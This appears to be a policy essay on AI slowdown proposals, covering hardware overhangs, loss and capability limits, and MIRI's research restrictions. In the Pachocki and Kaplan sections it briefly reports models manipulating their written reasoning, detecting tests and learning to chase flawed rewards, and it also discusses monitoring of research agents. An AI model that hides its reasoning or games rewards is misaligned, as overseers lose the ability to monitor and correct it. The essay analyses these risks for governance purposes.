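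Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is a rare case of a ban that was later reversed. Industry became much more productive in those years, so alcohol might have been much cheaper afterwards. The researcher could not find good data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

In the forum discussion, a participant proposed as an example the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of battleships until 1936 while aircraft kept improving. Counting a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one, the participant calculated that the US carrier fleet grew more than eightfold between the start of the war and 1945. AI Impacts' researcher found data on total tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. The data were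 also unreliable, with some figures apparently wrong by a factor of ten. Another participant objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. I find that explanation convincing, but the case still shows how quickly a country can build when it has the industry, better designs and an urgent reason.

AI Impacts concludes that overhangs are uncommon and suggests three reasons. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the strict guidelines that replaced the halt a year later remain partly in force. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people, who may not return when it ends. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too.

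The search is decent evidence against treating a leap as the default outcome, but weaker evidence that a leap can't happen, because few important technologies have been through a long pause that ended completely.

### Whether AI is different

A commenter on the AI Impacts post replied that AI may be an exception. In many technologies, progress depends mostly on research into the technology itself, so little overhang builds up when that research stops. Progress in AI may depend mostly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

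That reply was stronger when most GPUs went into machines for video games. According to Second Thoughts, the supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, or about fivefold a year, and AI companies paid for that growth. Chipmakers now depend heavily on AI, whereas racing cars never accounted for a noticeable share of jet engine sales.

They would not lose all of that business in a pause. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, an analysis of the 2026 debate by the investment firm Invesco, attributes demand for compute mainly to better models and wider use of AI. A slowdown threatens the first, but Invesco expects people to keep finding uses for existing models, especially as those become cheaper to run. Invesco was considering a milder slowdown than a ban on large training runs, but the same reasoning applies to a ban. The middle rows of the table therefore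 seem more realistic than the first or the last, and a three-year pause would probably create some overhang while still gaining a year or two.

### Whether racing uses up the overhang

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), disputes the argument for speed. It rejects the idea that change stays gradual as long as the smartest AIs occupy most of the world's hardware. Such an AI might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs could soon follow. There is a lot of room for efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. A large training run also leaves a run-time overhang anyway when it ends.

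The supplement also disputes that racing gives developers valuable experience. Developers grow AIs by training them and do not know how to make them care about what their designers want. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why growing more AIs sooner would solve that problem. Whether it would depends on how much researchers can learn from each generation of models, and Altman's argument for experimenting on real systems has some merit on this point.

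Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Altman justified haste partly by the danger of spare compute, then rushed to build far more of it. Racing attracts money, which pays for chips and for researchers who find better algorithms. The hardware figures support the objection. On the assumptions used for earlier examples, the world's 33 million H100-equivalents could perform about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, enough for about 140 training runs the size of Grok 4's. No company could assemble all those chips in one place, but the largest data centre alone could complete about three such runs in that time. After more than three years of racing, a better algorithm would still have a large amount of hardware to run on.

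### The slowdown debate of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He argues that today's models provide plenty of evidence about how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

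This accepts the logic of the overhang argument but reverses its practical conclusion. People who wanted to move fast in 2023 hoped to save time for a later stage, when models would be capable enough for researchers to learn something from them. If Amodei is right that this stage has arrived, researchers should use that time now. Altman agreed that companies need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This is only a partial change in his position, since he had already written about limiting the growth of compute in 2023.

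Amodei's proposal would also leave less unused room than a pause, because companies would continue to train new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would miss out on its benefits. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the negotiations fail, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing to China. This plan is meant to avoid a leap, but the US would have little freedom to go slowly in a close race.

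The critics in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) raise concerns about market power and China rather than spare compute. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson uses "overhangs" to mean problems that arise because models improve so quickly. He argues that a slowdown would reduce these overhangs and would therefore be convenient for the leading companies. Both his argument and the one about chips could be correct, since a slowdown could let businesses catch up with existing models while hardware for the next ones accumulated.

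### If progress comes in jumps

A pause can enlarge the jump caused by an algorithmic breakthrough. Suppose a method that makes training 100 times as efficient arrives just as a three-year pause would end, and leave ordinary algorithmic progress aside. Without the pause, developers would already be using 16 times today's compute, and the method would take them to the equivalent of about 1,600 times. After a pause, they would start from today's level and jump to the equivalent of about 1,600 times if chip sales had kept growing, 360 times if sales had stayed flat, or 100 times if the pause had covered hardware.

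The pause makes the leap larger unless it also stops hardware growth, but it never raises the level that AI reaches. The size of the leap should worry people who think society can adapt to AI in small steps. People who think AI would be uncontrollable above a certain level may prefer the pause even with the larger leap, because they should care more about when AI reaches that level. The hundredfold gain is the same in all four cases, so avoiding a pause does not reduce it.

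Researchers might also discover the method during the pause, making it possible to train the dangerous system without exceeding the cap on training compute in force. Frequent jumps therefore make a pause less reliable and its end more abrupt.

Ideas that work only at scale could add to the leap, since researchers could not test them properly until large runs resumed. Several might produce gains in the first few runs after a pause. But developers would also have to find out which ideas fail, and they might need a series of intermediate runs before risking the largest one.

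The capacity of optical cables once leapt in this way. It followed a clear trend, stalled, and then rose quickly until it was back on the trend. This is the closest match to the predicted pattern that AI Impacts found. Capacity stalled because engineers had reached the limits of one design and the next needed three changes that worked only in combination, not because a government had held the technology back. If AI depends on similar insights, progress may stall and leap whether or not anybody imposes a pause.

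## Limits on loss, capability or research instead of compute

According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic thinks a developer could keep building some of the world's most capable models without using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. If he is right, people who want to slow AI down need to limit something other than training compute. OpenAI has proposed limits on pretraining loss. Anthropic would rather measure what finished models can do, and the research institute MIRI wants to restrict research into better algorithms as well. To be useful after a breakthrough, a limit must reflect the algorithmic gain early enough for somebody to act, and outsiders must be able to check that developers comply.

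### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, but Pachocki had warned in September that it was becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning, and models with better pretraining can solve more problems without writing any.

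Loss reflects algorithmic gains that a FLOP count misses. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a loss of 0.85. A method 100 times as efficient would lower loss as much as 100 times the compute. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling laws, loss would fall about 21 percent, to 0.675, so the new model would cross the limit with the same training compute. The true exponent for OpenAI's test data may differ, but loss would still fall. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers loss to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

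A developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins. It can often predict the loss of a large run from smaller ones, so a limit on loss could block a run before it starts. Loss has also stayed informative for longer than benchmarks have. By the time of GPT-4, models scored close to the maximum on most benchmarks from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era.

A single limit on loss for all developers requires comparable scores, which they don't yet have. Loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, while another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Both losses total 200, so the models predict the file equally well, but the second model's average loss is 25 percent higher. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives both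 models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests that companies may need to report a figure of this kind, called bits per byte.

They also test on different text. Microsoft avoided both problems for its MAI-2 Base model because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. The model's loss was 0.819. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent body could fairly easily create a test set for all the leading companies. Losses could therefore probably be made comparable if the companies cooperate.

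Choosing the limits is harder, because nobody knows the floor below which loss cannot fall. On OpenAI's test set, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23 percent of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.50, but 55 percent if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so two limits that look close together could allow models with very different capabilities.

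### What a loss limit would miss

Kaplan replied in December 2026 that loss is an excellent research tool, because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has three drawbacks as a limit. The most important is that reinforcement learning can raise capability while loss stays the same. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

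Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, and OpenAI's history shows how serious it is. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. A limit slightly below GPT-4o's loss would not have stopped any of them.

This way around the limit may become less attractive. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning to get the same gain as from using 100 times as much compute to produce answers. Developers could make such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning, but he expects further ones to become impractical soon. A loss limit might then restrain developers more than it would have in 2024. But Larsen and colleagues find it plausible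 that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AIs. And if somebody found a much more efficient form of reinforcement learning, Ord's ratio would no longer apply, and pretraining loss would not reflect the change.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. In the company's automated audits, its models with larger pretrained bases behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary,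 partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. He accepts Pachocki's point that stronger base models can do more hidden reasoning, but thinks companies can make their monitoring models stronger at the same rate.

His remaining objection is that developers could make loss look worse and give up almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss. They could change how the size of the adjustments to the model shrinks towards the end of training, or add other objectives to next-token prediction. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that can never write the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because loss depends on the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next, and a single zero makes it infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would need to read the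 training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

Some changes would be hard to classify even with full access. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in a text. A completely new kind of algorithm might not predict text at all. LeCun's world models, for example, have no pretraining loss that can be compared with GPT-4's. A loss limit is therefore best at detecting jumps within the current paradigm.

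A limit on loss or capability applies to a new algorithm only when somebody uses it in a large run. Developers could spend the time under a limit looking for better training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised this problem in its reply. If ordinary progress made training six times as efficient during a one-year limit and one discovery added a factor of 100, the first run afterwards could use the combined 600-fold gain at once. The unused methods could also leak to a company or country outside the agreement.

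Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They argue that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves something unused that developers could exploit later. In their view, slowing AI does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

### Limits on what models can do

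Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with benchmark scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, would test its unreleased models. After training a new leading model, the company would wait before using it to develop more capable ones.

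An index score rises whether the improvement comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers, so a limit on it would have counted the gains from reasoning models. Kaplan thinks such a score is also harder to fake, because a company that wanted a lower score would have to make its product worse or lie. But this deterrent is weaker for models that the company does not sell. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Tests before release would come too late to catch an advance that the company was already using in its own research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally.

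The main weakness of any capability limit is that testers need a model to test. Before training, they can only rely on forecasts, which are least reliable for a new algorithm. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP, or 100 days on 46,000 H100s. If a new method cuts the requirement to 10^24 FLOP, the same cluster can train the system in a day.

Frequent tests during training would help only partly. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. If training runs at a constant speed, the last doubling takes half of the run, so testers would have 50 days in the slower case and 12 hours in the faster one. The developer also can't calculate effective compute until it knows how efficient the new method is.

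A capability threshold can still influence a company before it releases a model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that OpenAI temporarily slowed down after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra, then in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI made that decision under its own rules, so the case does not show that an outsider could have enforced the slowdown.

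Capability is also hard to measure precisely. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. A legal limit of 24 hours would have been useless for this model, because nobody could have shown whether it exceeded the limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A new kind of system might also have abilities that no existing test covers, which is why Pachocki wants a measure as general as loss.

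#### Tracking research from the inside

Measures of research speed could give some warning before a jump, since faster research makes a discovery more likely. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90 percent of it. A rapid rise in the share Claude leads would be a reason to expect more breakthroughs. But a regulator could not use it to predict when the next one would come, and one person could find an important algorithm without changing that share.

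Outsiders cannot collect this information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks do not show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide that evidence, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators would most need to see a breakthrough algorithm, but they might be least likely to be shown one, because it would be the company's most valuable secret.

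The waiting period has a similar problem. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new leading model for research to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic exempts safety research and decides for itself which research counts as safety research. Embedded evaluators with enough access could check individual projects, but they would need clear rules for research that is hard to classify.

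Loss and capability limits also don't help find an unknown developer, such as a start-up that trains a powerful system on a few hundred chips. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's list of what halting AI would take includes inspections, espionage, auditors placed inside AI organizations, and company reports on specific capabilities. Espionage is the only item on the list that could work against a developer who hides.

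### MIRI's restrictions on algorithmic research

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a treaty whose main provision was a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Better algorithms steadily weaken such a ban. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore combines compute caps and chip monitoring with restrictions on research into better algorithms.

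MIRI would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but it chose operation counts because they are relatively easy to define and measure. The draft's caps include a margin for algorithmic progress. It also prohibits using more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models will already be freely available, so governments can't stop people from using them, but MIRI thinks governments can stop people from making large changes to them. That may be optimistic, since 46 H100s could do 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors could not search every building that might hold 46 chips, so they would have to track the chips instead.

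The cap formula shows why MIRI includes research. In the earlier example, a dangerous system needs 10^29 FLOP with today's methods and the cap is 10^26. The table gives the time until a developer can train the system within the cap, depending on how much restrictions slow algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the system is within reach | Years left after a hundredfold jump |
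|---|---|---|
| 3 (no effective restriction) | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 1.3 | 26 | 8.8 |
| 1.1 | 72 | 24 |

If restrictions on research work even partly, a cap lasts for decades instead of years. They also make a sudden jump less likely, because fewer people are looking for better algorithms, and leave more time to respond if one happens. But enforcing a ban on research does not involve measuring anything, so if somebody secretly breaks it and finds a much better algorithm, inspectors may not find out until that person trains a large model, or a small one that turns out to be dangerous.

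#### Whether anyone could enforce it

Important research can leave very little physical evidence. Many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, including the transformer, took too little compute for chip monitoring to detect. Monitoring would detect the larger experiments behind most of the recent innovations, but not ideas worked out on a whiteboard. Whistleblowers could report research that monitoring misses, and Miotti's treaty would protect them.

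Research by AI agents may be easier to police than human research, because it runs on a company's computers and leaves records. Infobae reports that Anthropic monitored more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. Its systems blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. An inspector with access to such records could check whether agents were working on forbidden topics. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on automated AI research as one plausible way to slow the field. Such limits would address the avalanche of advances that Pachocki expects from AI, but they would not stop an insight by a human researcher.

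An inspector would still have to separate forbidden research from useful safety work. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made early assistants both safer and more useful, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only because developers built reasoning models. A broad ban on research would probably have stopped both, but researchers could get around a narrow one by describing capability work as safety work.

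#### Openness and concentration of power

Restricting algorithmic research would also conflict with the openness of science. Researchers learn from one another's papers and find errors in them, and universities could lose whole areas of computer science. MIRI's approach is the opposite of Plan A, which would publish algorithmic advances. Publication makes secret leads less likely, but it can also give dangerous methods to anyone with enough chips to use them.

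ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They follow it by training on American models' outputs, reading blog posts and picking up ideas that researchers share at parties. Restrictions in the United States alone would therefore slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they would have fewer American advances to copy. But a country that refused to join could still do its own research, so the restrictions would last only if the main AI powers all accepted them.

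A research ban could also entrench the companies already ahead. Their researchers would still know the methods they had developed in secret, while a university or start-up could not legally look for a more efficient alternative. MIRI's compute caps would reduce this advantage by preventing those companies from using their methods in large training runs. But governments would have to decide which research was dangerous and who could still do it, and officials might make exceptions for their own military or for companies they favoured.
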